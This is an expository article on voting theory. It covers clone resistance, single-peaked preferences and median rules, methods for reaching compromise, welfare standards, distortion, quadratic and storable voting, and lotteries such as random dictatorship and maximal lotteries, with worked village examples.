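Ranked pairs, the Schulze method, Split Cycle and instant-runoff voting resist clones. But equal margins are common in an evenly divided group, and Holliday and Pacuit explain that the version of ranked pairs that tries every order of equal majorities can then fail to resist clones. Zavist and Tideman fixed this by using one designated voter's ballot to set the order, which violates anonymity. Tideman later suggested trying each voter in that role and accepting every option that wins at least once, which restores anonymity but can bring back ties.

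A stricter condition, composition consistency, also restricts which of the clones may win. In *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) find that most well-known clone-resistant rules fail this condition. They identify a variant of ranked pairs that satisfies it and a way to modify any neutral rule to satisfy it.

Two options are no longer exact clones if even one voter ranks something between them, so exact clones are unlikely in a large electorate. Delemazure therefore measures how close two options are to being clones, for example by the share of voters who rank another option between them. With four or more options, removing one of the two can change the result under instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and the Schulze method, however small that share is. But in real votes from Scottish local elections, figure-skating judgements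 and small deliberating juries, the closer two options were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the result, especially under the clone-resistant rules.

An option can spoil an election even if it is nothing like a clone of another option. In Holliday and Pacuit's simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, 37 of 100 voters rank Republican > Democrat > Progressive, 29 rank Democrat > Progressive > Republican, and 34 rank Progressive > Democrat > Republican. Head to head, the Democrat would beat the Progressive 66–34 and the Republican 63–37. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the Democrat first, for having the fewest first-place votes, and the Progressive wins. Without the Republican, the Democrat would have won. Split Cycle guarantees that a winner remains among the winners when a new option is added, provided more voters prefer the winner to the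 new option than the reverse. Ranked pairs, the Schulze method and maximin do not guarantee this.

### Options on a line

Cycles cannot occur if the options lie on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their own ideal point in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked, and the ideal point is the person's peak. Preferences over temperatures and pension contribution rates are often single-peaked. An exception is someone who thinks a pension is worth having only at a high rate, and so prefers both 0% and 10% to 5%.

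Suppose five people share an office and their ideal temperatures are 18, 20, 22, 23 and 25 degrees. The median, 22, is the Condorcet winner. The people at 22, 23 and 25 prefer it to anything lower, and those at 18, 20 and 22 prefer it to anything higher.

If the person at 22 leaves, the middle of the group becomes the range from 20 to 23, the two middle peaks. The people at 23 and 25 prefer 21 degrees to anything lower, and those at 18 and 20 prefer it to anything higher, so no temperature can get more than two of the four votes against it. The same is true of every temperature in the range, and any two of them tie 2–2. Temperatures outside the range can still lose by a majority. For example, 19 loses to 20 by three votes to one.

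The width of the unbeaten range also shows how divided the group is. If the two middle peaks among 100 people are 20.9 and 21.1 degrees, the unbeaten temperatures differ by at most 0.2 degrees, so it matters little which one is chosen. If 50 people want 18 degrees and 50 want 24, every temperature from 18 to 24 is unbeaten.

Taking the midpoint of the two middle peaks rewards exaggeration. In the office of four, the midpoint is 21.5. If the person at 20 claims to want 18, the middle peaks become 18 and 23 and the midpoint falls to 20.5, which that person prefers.

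Hervé Moulin solves this by adding fixed ballots that belong to nobody and taking the median of all the ballots. With an even number of voters, one fixed ballot is enough to produce a single median. If the office of four adds one at 21.5, the median is 21.5, and it stays there when the person at 20 claims to want 18. Lying can only leave the median unchanged or move it further from the liar's peak. If the fixed ballot is outside the range between the two middle peaks, the rule picks the middle peak closer to it.

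In 1980, Moulin proved a general version of this idea that allows more than one extra ballot. When n voters have single-peaked preferences, a rule that uses only their peaks is anonymous, Pareto efficient and impossible to manipulate by misreporting exactly when it takes the median of those peaks and n − 1 fixed ballots. For example, 100 voters require 99 fixed ballots. Putting 49 at the bottom of the scale, 49 at the top and one at 21.5 has the same effect as adding only the one at 21.5, because the other 98 cancel out.

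An uneven arrangement of fixed ballots works like a supermajority rule. With 69 at the bottom and 30 at the top, the result is the highest level that at least 70 of the 100 voters want to reach or exceed. A consortium of oil companies in Iran adopted a similar rule in 1954, setting annual output at the highest level that members with 70% of the shares supported.

Whoever places the fixed ballots has some control over the result, as does whoever sets a fixed tie-breaking order. The office could place them at the current temperature, which would favour the status quo, or at one recommended by someone outside the group. The choice matters more when the middle peaks are further apart. If they are 20.9 and 21.1 degrees, moving a single fixed ballot changes the result by at most 0.2 degrees. If 50 people want 18 degrees and 50 want 24, a single fixed ballot anywhere between those temperatures decides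 the result.

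## Compromise options and strength of preference

When 50 people want an office at 18 degrees and 50 want it at 24, many would suggest 21 as a compromise, but majority comparisons give it no advantage. The same is true of option C whenever 50 people rank three options A, C, B and the other 50 rank them B, C, A.

A ties with B, and C ties with both, so all the margins are zero. Each option gets 100 points under Borda, as in the earlier example of two opposite rankings. A neutral rule could still pick C, but a neutral rule that uses only the margins has to return all three options.

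If one of B's supporters adopts the opposite ranking, A beats both B and C by 51–49, which makes it the Condorcet winner. It also wins the Borda count, with 102 points to 100 for C and 98 for B. A also wins under plurality and under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates C first because nobody ranks it first.

Borda ties the three options at 50–50 because it gives a second place half the points of a first place. If a rule gives 1 point for a first place, s for a second and 0 for a last, C gets 100 × s points and A and B get 50 each, so C wins if s is more than 0.5. At 51–49, C wins if s is more than 0.51. Veto, for which s is 1, picks C in both cases.

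The right value of s depends on how much people like C, and rankings don't contain that information. Suppose everyone values their first choice at 3 units and their last at 1. If C is worth 2.9 to everyone, its total value is 290 units, compared with 200 for A or B. If C is worth 1.1, its total is only 110. The rankings would be the same whether C is a good site halfway between the other two or a cramped one that both sides barely tolerate.

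### Methods that can select the compromise

On an approval ballot, people mark every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. If everyone marks their top two, C gets 100 marks and A and B get 50 each, but if everyone marks only their favourite, C gets none. The method works well only if people draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable in similar places and report it honestly.

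A's supporters have a reason not to mark C, since doing so can help C defeat A. Suppose that all 50 of B's supporters mark B and C, that 49 of A's 50 supporters mark only A, and that a random draw breaks ties. If the last of A's supporters also marks only A, all three options tie on 50 marks, and that voter's expected value is (3 + 1 + c)/3 units, where c is the value of C. If that voter marks C as well, C wins outright, which is better for the voter exactly when c is more than 2, the midpoint between the values of their first and last choices. If A has 51 supporters and B has 49, A's supporters can block the compromise by all marking only A, which then wins outright even if C is worth 2.9 units to everyone.

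Under majority judgment, a method Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed, voters grade each option on a scale such as Excellent, Good, Fair and Poor, and the option with the highest median grade wins. Suppose 100 voters split evenly between A and B, and each grades their favourite Excellent, C Good and the other option Poor. Each option then has two middle grades, and majority judgment uses the lower one. For A and B this is Poor, so C wins. C's win depends on this convention, because the higher middle grade would put A and B ahead of C. If the split is 51–49 in A's favour, both of A's middle grades are Excellent and A wins.

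Voting by median grade relies on "Good" meaning roughly the same to everyone. It does limit exaggeration, because someone who already grades an option below its median cannot pull the median down by grading it even lower. In an exit poll that Balinski and Laraki ran at the 2007 French presidential election, the centrist François Bayrou would have won on median grades, although he came third in the official vote. But the sample was not representative, and the method does not always favour the centre. In an example with seven candidates from far left to far right, 303 voters are on the left, 50 in the centre and 297 on the right. With one plausible set of grades, five candidates have the same median, and the method's tie-break elects the second candidate from the left, although voters prefer the centre candidate to that one by 347 to 202.

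Brams and Kilgour's *Fallback Bargaining* describes a procedure that needs only rankings. Everyone starts by accepting only their first choice, then everyone adds their second, and so on until they all accept the same option. In the example, everyone accepts C in the second round. The procedure can also stop when a majority agrees, which may change the result.

| Method | 50–50 | 51–49 | 99–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
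| Borda | A, B and C tie | A | A |
| Approval, everyone marks their top two | C | C | C |
| Approval, everyone marks only their favourite | A and B tie | A | A |
| Median grade | C | A | A |
| Fallback bargaining until everyone agrees | C | C | C |
| Fallback bargaining until a majority agrees | C | A | A |

When everyone must agree, one person can impose C on 99 others who prefer A. Requiring unanimity may suit two countries negotiating a treaty, but it is hard to defend in a village vote. Fallback bargaining also treats each step down a ranking as an equal concession, which makes it vulnerable to near-copies of an option. Suppose A's supporters nominate two near-copies of A, called A′ and A″, and rank the options A, A′, A″, C, B, while B's supporters rank them B, C, A, A′, A″. Everyone accepts A in the third round, before A's supporters reach C.

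Two organised parties can also reach C without counting votes. Barberà (2021), in *Compromising on Compromise Rules*, proposes mechanisms in which one party draws up a shortlist and the other chooses from it. If A's party has to list two of the three options, its best list is A and C, because the other party would choose B from any list that included it. The other party then chooses C. A list of one would lead to A instead, and a list of three would lead to B. The method ignores the size of the parties.

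### Three standards of welfare

To judge whether C is the better outcome, the group needs a standard for combining people's utilities. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the group and 1 to the other half. In the example, C could be the first option and A the second.

Utilitarian welfare is the sum of everyone's utilities, so A and C tie. Nash welfare is the product, so C is better, because each pair of people from opposite sides contributes 2 × 2 = 4 under C and 3 × 1 = 3 under A. Egalitarian welfare is the utility of the worst-off person, which is 2 under C and 1 under A. The table shows how low C's value could fall before C lost to A in an evenly divided group, and how many supporters A would need to beat C if C's value stayed at 2.

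| Standard | C beats A at 50–50 if it is worth more than | Supporters A needs, out of 100, if C is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 2 | 51 |
| Nash | 1.73 | 64 |
| Egalitarian | 1 | 100 |

Under the utilitarian standard, large gains for some people can make up for losses to others, however the gains and losses are spread. The egalitarian standard gives a lone dissenter as much influence as fallback bargaining does. With a 99–1 split, it would choose C over A even if C were worth only 1.1 to everyone.

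Nash welfare is a middle course, but its results depend on where zero is. If zero is the value of each person's last choice, A gives its opponents nothing, so its product is zero and C wins at any value above the minimum. If every utility is 10 units higher, C wins only if it is worth more than 11.96, almost the utilitarian threshold of 12. In bargaining problems, zero usually stands for what each person gets if there is no agreement.

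### What one comparison per person can reveal

These standards are all of little use without information about utilities, and a vote count contains very little of that information. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish an indifferent group from two strongly opposed halves.

An even split may not reveal which option has the higher average utility. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common model of noisy choice, the logarithm of a person's odds of choosing A over B equals A's utility to that person minus B's. Suppose that 25 of 100 people choose A 95% of the time and the other 75 choose it 35% of the time. The expected count is 50–50, but A is better by 0.27 units per person on average, because the 25 people's strong preference for A outweighs the other 75's weak preference for B. A group of indifferent people would have the same expected count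 but an average difference of zero. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ambiguity disappears only if the chance of choosing A rises linearly with the difference in utility.

Under stronger assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes each option by a list of features, such as location and cost, and each person by a list of weights on those features. A person's utility for an option is the weighted sum of its features. If researchers can ask about any combination of features and sample as many people as they need, they can work out the average weights from the answers.

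The average weights don't show what divides the group. Suppose the village has to choose a site and a budget. In one scenario, people care almost only about the site, and half want A and half want B. In another, they care almost only about the budget, and half want a large one and half a small one. The council prepares two questions, "A with a large budget or B with a small one?" and "A with a small budget or B with a large one?" If each person answers only one of them, both questions split 50–50 in both scenarios.

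If each person answers both questions, the two scenarios produce different answers. People who care about the site choose A twice or B twice, and people who care about the budget choose each site once. The council then knows whether to look for a compromise on the site or on the budget.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person reveal the full distribution of weights, given enough people and questions. One comparison per person reveals the averages of odd powers of the weights. Even powers are products of odd ones, so researchers can find their averages from pairs of answers by the same people. One question per person is also enough if people say whether they strongly prefer one option, for almost any definition of "strongly". Halpern and colleagues report a similar result for two noisy comparisons, and another for questions where people choose the best of three options.

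A village with two fixed sites doesn't meet these assumptions, because the council can't build a site with whatever combination of features it wants to ask about. More importantly, Ge and colleagues give everyone's list of weights the same overall length. This excludes anyone who is indifferent to everything and fixes in advance how strongly people care compared with one another.

Repeating the same question also shows how stable each answer is. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, formalise the idea behind Moody's repeated taste tests. Their measure of lasting disagreement takes how often two different people disagree, subtracts how often people contradict their own earlier answers, and doubles the result. In a 50–50 group, it is 0 if everyone answers at random and 1 if nobody ever switches.

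Asking the same question repeatedly can't distinguish people who have no preference from people whose preference keeps changing, but letting them abstain can. Without that option, a 51–49 count is compatible with 98% of people having no preference. Repetition also doesn't measure the strength of a preference, since someone with a slight but settled preference gives the same answer every time. Saravanan and colleagues have tested their method only on synthetic data.

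### How costly a choice based on rankings can be

A group that doesn't know how strongly people feel about the options can still calculate how bad its choice might be. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of voters' total dissatisfaction with the option a rule picks to their total dissatisfaction with the best option, over all strengths of preference that fit the ballots. In metric distortion, voters and options are points in space, and a voter's dissatisfaction is their distance from the chosen option.

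Suppose that sites A and B are 4 km apart on a straight road. Fifty villagers live at A, and the other 50 live at the midpoint, a few steps closer to B. Each votes for the nearer site, so the vote is 50–50. The total distance to A is 50 × 0 + 50 × 2 = 100 km, and the total distance to B is 50 × 4 + 50 × 2 = 300 km, three times as far. A coin toss gives an average total of 200 km, twice the distance to A.

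In the mirror-image case, A's supporters live at the midpoint, a few steps closer to A, and B's supporters live at B. Every villager casts the same ballot as before, but now the villagers' total distance is 100 km to B and 300 km to A. A deterministic rule, which uses no randomness, must pick the same site both times, so in one of the two cases it picks the site with three times the total distance. This applies to a fixed order and to a rule that follows the chair's ballot.

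A lottery that picks A with probability p averages 3 − 2p times the optimum in the first case and 1 + 2p times in the mirror image. The worse ratio is lowest when p is one half and both equal 2, so a fair coin gives a better guarantee than any other odds.

An even split is the worst case for majority rule with two options. If a share q of the voters prefers the winner, the voters' total distance to the winner is at most 2/q − 1 times the optimum. The ratio reaches this bound when the winner's supporters are at the midpoint between the two options and everyone else is at the losing option. The bound is 3 at 50–50, 2.92 at 51–49, 2 when two thirds prefer the winner, and 1.22 at 90–10.

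More options don't make the problem much worse for the best rules. Shah (2026) reports in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* that the best deterministic rules never exceed a ratio of 3, however many options there are, although ranked pairs can reach at least 5. The lowest ratio that lotteries can guarantee is between about 2.113 and 2.144. The upper figure comes from Shah's preprint, and Shah used an AI model to obtain the proofs, then checked them.

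Distances also show when C is a good compromise. Suppose C is on the road halfway between A and B, and each villager lives half a kilometre from their preferred site, towards C. The villagers' rankings are ACB and BCA, as in the original example. The total distance is 150 km to C and 200 km to A or B. Now suppose C is up a side road, 3.9 km from both sites, and the villagers live at A and B. The rankings are the same, but the total distance is 390 km to C and 200 km to A or B.

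Asking villagers one question, whether their preference is strong, would settle the two-site case. Those who live at A would say yes and those at the midpoint would say no, so counting only strong preferences would pick A. In the mirror-image case, it would pick B. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) reports the general result.

### Ways to measure intensity

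The simplest method is to ask people to rate the options from 0 to 10 and add up the ratings. Suppose 100 villagers are split 50–50 between sites A and B, and each honestly rates their preferred site 7 and the other 4. Both sites get 550 points. If one of A's supporters instead gives A 10 and B 0, A wins by 553 to 546. When the group is evenly divided, one person can decide the result by exaggerating. If everyone exaggerates this way, each rating becomes 10 or 0 and the village is back to a 50–50 vote.

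Response times are harder to exaggerate if people don't know they're being timed. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Time will tell* (2018) shows how response times can reveal preferences between options that nobody compared directly. For example, if people choose A over C more quickly than they choose B over C, they probably prefer A to B. In a 50–50 survey, fast answers would suggest two opposed camps and slow answers would suggest indifference. But people also read at different speeds, and if voters knew that fast answers counted for more, they would answer as fast as they could.

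Quadratic voting discourages exaggeration by making each extra vote cost more than the last. People can buy as many votes as they like, but v votes cost v² credits, so 5 votes cost 25 credits and 10 votes cost 100. Suppose a win for A is worth u credits to a person, and each extra vote raises A's chance of winning by a small amount k. Each extra vote is then worth ku and costs roughly 2v. The person should stop buying when these are equal, at v = ku/2, which is proportional to u. If the 50 supporters of A have twice as much at stake as the 50 supporters of B, they buy twice as many votes and A wins.

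*Quadratic Voting* (2018), by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl, develops the theory and shows that only a quadratic price makes votes proportional to intensity in this way. The argument requires everyone to have the same estimate of k and to act alone. Ten people who buy one vote each pay 10 credits in total, while one person who buys ten pays 100, so organised groups and people with false identities can get the same number of votes for fewer credits. If the credits are real money, rich people can also buy more votes without caring more.

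Giving everyone an equal budget of artificial credits solves the money problem, but the group needs several issues to vote on. If the firehouse is the only one and unspent credits are worthless, everyone spends their whole budget on it and the vote is 50–50 again. With several issues, the way people divide their credits shows which ones matter most to them. In *Quadratic Voting in the Wild* (2017), David Quarfoot and colleagues compared this method with ordinary rating scales in an online survey. Ratings clustered at the ends and in the middle of the scale, while quadratic votes were closer to a bell curve. This suggests that people made finer distinctions when votes used up credits, but not that the group would have made better decisions.

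Storable votes, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, use the same idea without quadratic pricing. People get one vote for each decision and can save it for a later one. Suppose the village splits 50–50 over the firehouse, and the same two sides then disagree over a playground. One side cares mainly about the firehouse and the other mainly about the playground. Ordinary voting produces two ties. With storable votes, if the playground side saves its first votes, it loses the firehouse vote 50–0 but wins the playground vote 100–50, so each side gets its way on the issue it cares about more.

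In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (2006), Casella, Andrew Gelman and Thomas Palfrey found that groups in the laboratory gained about as much as the theory predicts, even though people often didn't follow its optimal strategy. Outside the laboratory, voters have to guess which decisions will come later, and whoever sets the agenda can exploit this by holding back an issue until the other side has used its votes.

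### Comparing intensities between people

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that no observation can establish how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. Multiplying all of one villager's utilities by 10 doesn't change their ranking of the sites or their choices between lotteries, but it can change which site has the highest total utility.

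The objection affects Nash welfare less than the other two standards. Utilitarian welfare compares people's gains and losses, and egalitarian welfare compares how well off they are. Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, avoids both comparisons because multiplying one person's utilities by 10 multiplies every option's product by 10 and leaves the ranking of options unchanged, though it still requires a zero point for each person.

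A group can also adopt a common scale because it seems fair, without claiming that it measures anything. For example, it can give everyone an equal budget of credits or storable votes. Shah describes another convention, which makes each person's utilities add up to 1. A villager who hardly cares then counts as much as one whose life may depend on the firehouse. Even with this convention, rankings can be a poor guide when there are many options. The worst-case ratio grows with the square of the number of options for the best deterministic rules, and with its square root for the best lotteries. Metric distortion doesn't need the convention, but only because it assumes that a kilometre matters equally to everyone.

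*Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) builds a common scale from probabilities instead. In its example, two Roman consuls must agree on a policy and face a random default if they don't. They compare proposals by the probability that each of them would be worse off under the default. If the default is a coin toss between A and B, each side has a one-half chance of doing worse than under C. If the proposal is A, the chance is one half for A's supporters and zero for B's. C therefore scores as well as A for one side and better for the other. However, C gets the same scores whether it is worth 1.1 or 2.9, so in this example the scale is comparable between people only because it leaves out intensity.

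Amartya Sen argued in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that some decisions need only a rough comparison. In the first distortion example, suppose the 50 villagers near the midpoint live 10 metres closer to B than to A. The 50 who live at A are 4,000 metres from B. A is the better site unless each metre matters more than 400 times as much to the villagers near the midpoint as to those at A.

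## Choosing the answer by lottery

A group that cannot compare how strongly its members feel can still divide the chance of winning between the options. Alabama and Michigan draw lots only after a tie, but some voting rules use a lottery whether or not there is a tie. These rules use the ballots to set each option's chance of winning, then draw the answer according to those chances.

For these rules, anonymity requires that the probabilities stay the same when voters swap ballots, and neutrality requires that when the options swap labels, their probabilities swap too. In the village that splits 50–50 between sites A and B, swapping the labels leaves the tally unchanged, so each site must get a probability of one half. This causes no contradiction, because the rule no longer has to pick A or B from the ballots alone. The lottery equalizes only the chances, since the firehouse still goes to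 the site that one side wanted.

### Drawing one ballot

Random dictatorship, also called random ballot, draws one voter, with the same chance for everyone, and picks that voter's favourite. Each option's probability of winning is therefore its share of first places. With 100 voters, a 50–50 split gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. If one voter switches from B to A, the probabilities change only slightly, to 0.51 and 0.49.

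The rule treats all voters equally and all options equally, however many there are of each. It is also Pareto efficient, since the drawn voter ranks no other option above the chosen one.

A lottery weighted by vote share sometimes overrules a clear majority. If 100 people split 51–49, the expected number who get their way is 0.51 × 51 + 0.49 × 49 = 50.02, against 51 under majority rule. At 75–25, where the gap is widest, it is 62.5 against 75.

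*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) treats random dictatorship and simple majority rule as the two extremes of a large family of rules for two options. One rule in between draws ballots until one option has two votes. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) calls this rule "first to get two". In a large electorate that splits 60–40, it gives the majority option a probability of about 0.65.

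### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery picks the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other by majority, whenever there is one, and uses chance only when there is none. Fishburn studied the idea in 1984. It can be explained as a game in which two players each secretly name an option, and the first player's payoff is the majority margin of their option over the other player's. A maximal lottery is an optimal mixed strategy for this game, meaning a set of probabilities for naming the options that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. Halpern and colleagues describe a method for training language models, Nash learning from human feedback, that also works directly with pairwise preferences.

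At 51–49, A's margin over B is 2. Against an opponent who always names A, a player who names A with probability p gets −2(1 − p) on average, which is a loss unless p is 1. The maximal lottery therefore always picks A. At 50–50, every payoff is 0, so every lottery between A and B is maximal.

When three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, the majorities form a cycle, each with a margin of 1. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three options. The lottery's average payoff is c − b against A, a − c against B and b − a against C. None of these can be negative, so c ≥ b ≥ a ≥ c. All three probabilities are therefore equal, at one third each.

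When the margins between sites are unequal, the sites' chances are unequal too. In the near-tied cycle of 101 villagers, site A beats B by 1, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 5. Each site's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 3/9, B gets 5/9 and C gets 1/9. Random dictatorship gives them 0.32, 0.35 and 0.34, because it counts only first choices.

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, note that the maximal lottery is unique when the number of voters is odd. When an even number of voters leaves several, adding any single ballot leaves only one. This does little to help an evenly divided group. In the compromise profile, where 50 people rank the options A, C, B and 50 rank them B, C, A, every margin is zero. Always picking C, always picking A, and tossing a coin between A and B are then all maximal lotteries, so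 the group needs another rule to choose among them.

The main argument for maximal lotteries is that they satisfy two kinds of consistency. Population-consistency means that if two separate electorates both choose the same lottery, the rule must also allow the combined electorate to choose it. Composition-consistency means that adding clones must not change the other options' chances, and that the clones must divide their joint probability as they would in a vote among themselves.

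Random dictatorship satisfies the first condition but not all of the second. Suppose 30 villagers rank A, A′, B, another 20 rank A′, A, B, and the remaining 50 rank B, A′, A. Random dictatorship chooses A with probability 0.3, A′ with 0.2 and B with 0.5. But 70 of the 100 villagers prefer A′ to A, so if those were the only two options, it would choose A′ with probability 0.7. Composition-consistency therefore requires dividing the pair's combined 0.5 in the same proportion, with 0.35 for A′ and 0.15 for A. Random dictatorship uses only first choices, so how B's supporters rank A and A′ has no effect on the division. Every maximal lottery here gives A no chance.

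Brandl and colleagues prove that no rule that returns only a set of winners can satisfy both conditions, given some basic requirements such as not tying too often. Borda satisfies population-consistency but is affected by clones, while ranked pairs is not affected by clones but violates population-consistency. Among rules that return lotteries, only the one that returns all maximal lotteries satisfies both conditions.

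The original proof describes an electorate by the share of voters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt extend it to electorates with a finite number of voters, but show that it requires infinitely many possible options. If the number of possible options is finite but at least four, some other rules also satisfy both conditions. A village that votes once has little reason to care about merging electorates. Protection against clones matters more to it, and random dictatorship already keeps clones of A from changing B's chances.

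### Why random dictatorship survives strategic voting

Voters often have a reason not to vote for their favourite. Lederer (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Social Choice Theory*, cites an estimate that at least 10% of voters in the 2019 British general election voted for a party they liked less because it had a better chance of winning. A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever manipulate it in this way.

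The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies when voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win. Under these conditions, the only strategyproof resolute rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins. With two options, majority rule with a fixed tie-break is strategyproof.

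In 1977 Gibbard extended the analysis to lotteries. Here a rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting their ranking, for any utilities consistent with that ranking. Lederer (2025) explains in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* that, again with at least three options, random dictatorship with equal chances is the only such rule that is anonymous and always picks an option if everyone ranks it first.

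Random dictatorship is strategyproof because a ballot matters only if the draw selects it, and then it decides the result alone. In a group of 100, someone who names C instead of their favourite, A, moves a 1% chance of winning from A to C. This makes the voter worse off however the other 99 vote, so they gain nothing from polls or guesses about the others' votes.

Other rules fail because swapping two adjacent options, A and B, in a voter's ranking can change the chances of a third option, C. A voter who cares about C but hardly about the difference between A and B would then gain by making the swap or by reversing it. Maximal lotteries have this weakness. In the near-tied cycle, one villager who ranks the sites C, B, A can report C, A, B. This raises the probability of C, their first choice, from 1/9 to 3/11 and lowers that of A, their last choice, from 3/9 to 3/11.

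A majority vote between two options drawn at random is also strategyproof. But if everyone ranks A first among three options, the draw leaves A out one time in three, and the group gets an option that nobody ranked first.

### Using the lottery to reach a compromise

Random dictatorship, the rule safest from strategic voting, can be very wasteful. In the compromise profile, suppose each person values their favourite site at 1, C at 0.8 and the other side's site at 0. Random dictatorship gives A and B a 50% chance each, so everyone's expected value is 0.5. Everyone would be better off with C, but random dictatorship never picks it because nobody ranks it first. The same would be true if C were worth 0.99, but if it were worth 0.3, everyone would prefer the lottery.

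Random dictatorship is strategyproof for individuals but not for groups. Two villagers from opposite sides could agree to name C, which would move 0.01 of probability from A and 0.01 from B to C. Each would gain 0.02 × 0.8 − 0.01 = 0.006. But neither has a selfish reason to keep the bargain, because either could gain another 0.002 by going back to their favourite.

*Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) describes a voting method that removes the reason to break an agreement on a compromise. Each person names one option on a consensus ballot and one on a fallback ballot. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, one fallback ballot, drawn at random, determines the winner.

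If everyone else names C as the consensus, a villager who refuses brings back the whole lottery, rather than just moving 0.01 of the probability from C to their favourite. That villager's expected value falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Agreement on C is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by voting differently. On the fallback ballot, villagers always do best by naming their true favourite, for the same reason as under random dictatorship.

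This works because the fallback is a random ballot. In one example, six of ten people prefer the status quo, A, four prefer B, and everyone likes C almost as much as their favourite. If the fallback were the status quo or a majority vote, the six could get A by refusing to agree. With a random ballot, they would get A only 60% of the time, so they should accept C if it is worth more than 0.6 to them.

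The two sides can agree on C only if each side values it more than that side's share of the group. If both sides value C at 0.8, they can agree on it at any split closer than 80–20. At 99–1, the larger side would refuse C and take its 99% chance of A, so a lone dissenter can't impose C as one could under fallback bargaining.

Agreement on C is not the only equilibrium. If several people refuse, none of them can restore the agreement alone, so none loses anything by refusing. Heitzig and Simmons rule out such cases by assuming that groups of voters can coordinate. They prove that if some option is better than the lottery for at least one voter and worse for none, the only outcomes that no group would want to change are efficient agreements on options that nobody likes less than the lottery. Their proof also assumes that voters know one another's preferences, which is more plausible for a committee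 than for a town.

Requiring unanimity is also fragile. If each of 100 villagers has a 1% chance of forgetting to name C, the chance that all of them remember is only 37%. Heitzig and colleagues therefore propose MaxParC, in which a voter who rates C at 10 promises to approve C if fewer than 10% of voters don't approve it. Once approvals are settled, the method draws one ballot at random. Of the options that voter approves, the one with the most approvals overall wins.

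If 99 villagers rate C at 10 and one rates it at 0, C still wins with probability 0.99, but the holdout's expected value rises from 0.8 to 0.802, so he gains slightly by not cooperating. If the other 99 rate C at 1, a single refusal cancels every approval of C, so nobody gains by refusing. Higher ratings protect the compromise from mistakes but expose it to free riders, and voters have to judge which is the greater danger.

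In a second method, the Nash lottery, voters rate each option, and the rule chooses the probabilities that maximise the product of everyone's expected ratings. If the villagers rate honestly, it picks C for certain whenever C is worth at least the larger side's share. Its drawback is that the count requires numerical optimisation, so voters can't easily check it.

Heitzig and Simmons simulated over 2.5 million decisions for *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020), measuring satisfaction on a scale from 0% for a voter's last choice to 100% for their first. Average satisfaction was about 67% under plurality, 61% under MaxParC and the Nash lottery, and 57% under random ballot. MaxParC still left a good deal to chance, as its most likely option had about a 65% chance of winning on average. The assumptions about the simulated voters' preferences affected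 most results more than their voting behaviour did.

### Fair chances and fair results

The village can be fair to both sides in two ways. A coin toss gives everyone the same chance before the draw, but half the villagers then get 1 and half get 0. Choosing C gives everyone the same result. When C is worth 0.8, there is no conflict, because C also gives every villager a higher expected value than the coin toss.

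The conflict appears when C is worth, say, 0.45. The toss is worth 0.5 to each villager beforehand, so all 100 prefer it. Someone who cares only about an equal final result would still choose C, against everyone's wishes. That seems hard to justify if the villagers understand the odds and can bear the loss. It is easier to justify if losing would be a disaster, although the values 0 and 1 would then probably understate the stakes.

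In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that if only results matter, a fair coin toss is no better than simply handing the prize to one side. In the village, always choosing A gives 50 people 1 and 50 people 0, and so does the toss. Most people would still think the toss fairer, so chances must matter too. They need not matter as much as results, because B's supporters would still have a long wait for a fire engine if they lost, even if they accepted that the toss was fair.

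Repeating a lottery makes equal chances more likely to produce roughly equal results. If the same two sides toss a fair coin for each of 100 equally important decisions, each side wins between 40 and 60 of them about 96% of the time. Heitzig and Simmons compare a couple who toss a coin once to decide who will rule the household with a couple who toss one for each everyday decision. Both methods give the spouses equal chances, but only the second is likely to give them roughly equal shares of the decisions.

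### Practical objections

Separate draws can give different answers to identical cases. Suppose two households apply to keep bees, and the villagers split 51–49 in favour of each application. If the council uses random dictatorship and draws a ballot for each household, it will allow one and refuse the other about half the time. The refused household can reasonably object that its application was no different. Under a maximal lottery, the council would allow both, because a majority favours each. The council could also draw once and apply the answer to every similar case, but then the less popular answer has a 49% chance of becoming the general rule, and the results no longer even out over many draws.

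Voters also have to trust the draw. If 99 people vote for A and one votes for B, a recount can confirm those totals, but it can't show whether B won the lottery fairly. B would win an honest draw one time in 100, but a dishonest official could also have rigged the result. Publishing the probabilities first and drawing in public would help. Random dictatorship is less open to fraud in one respect, because changing one ballot out of 100 moves the probabilities by only 0.01, whereas in a tied majority vote it decides the result.

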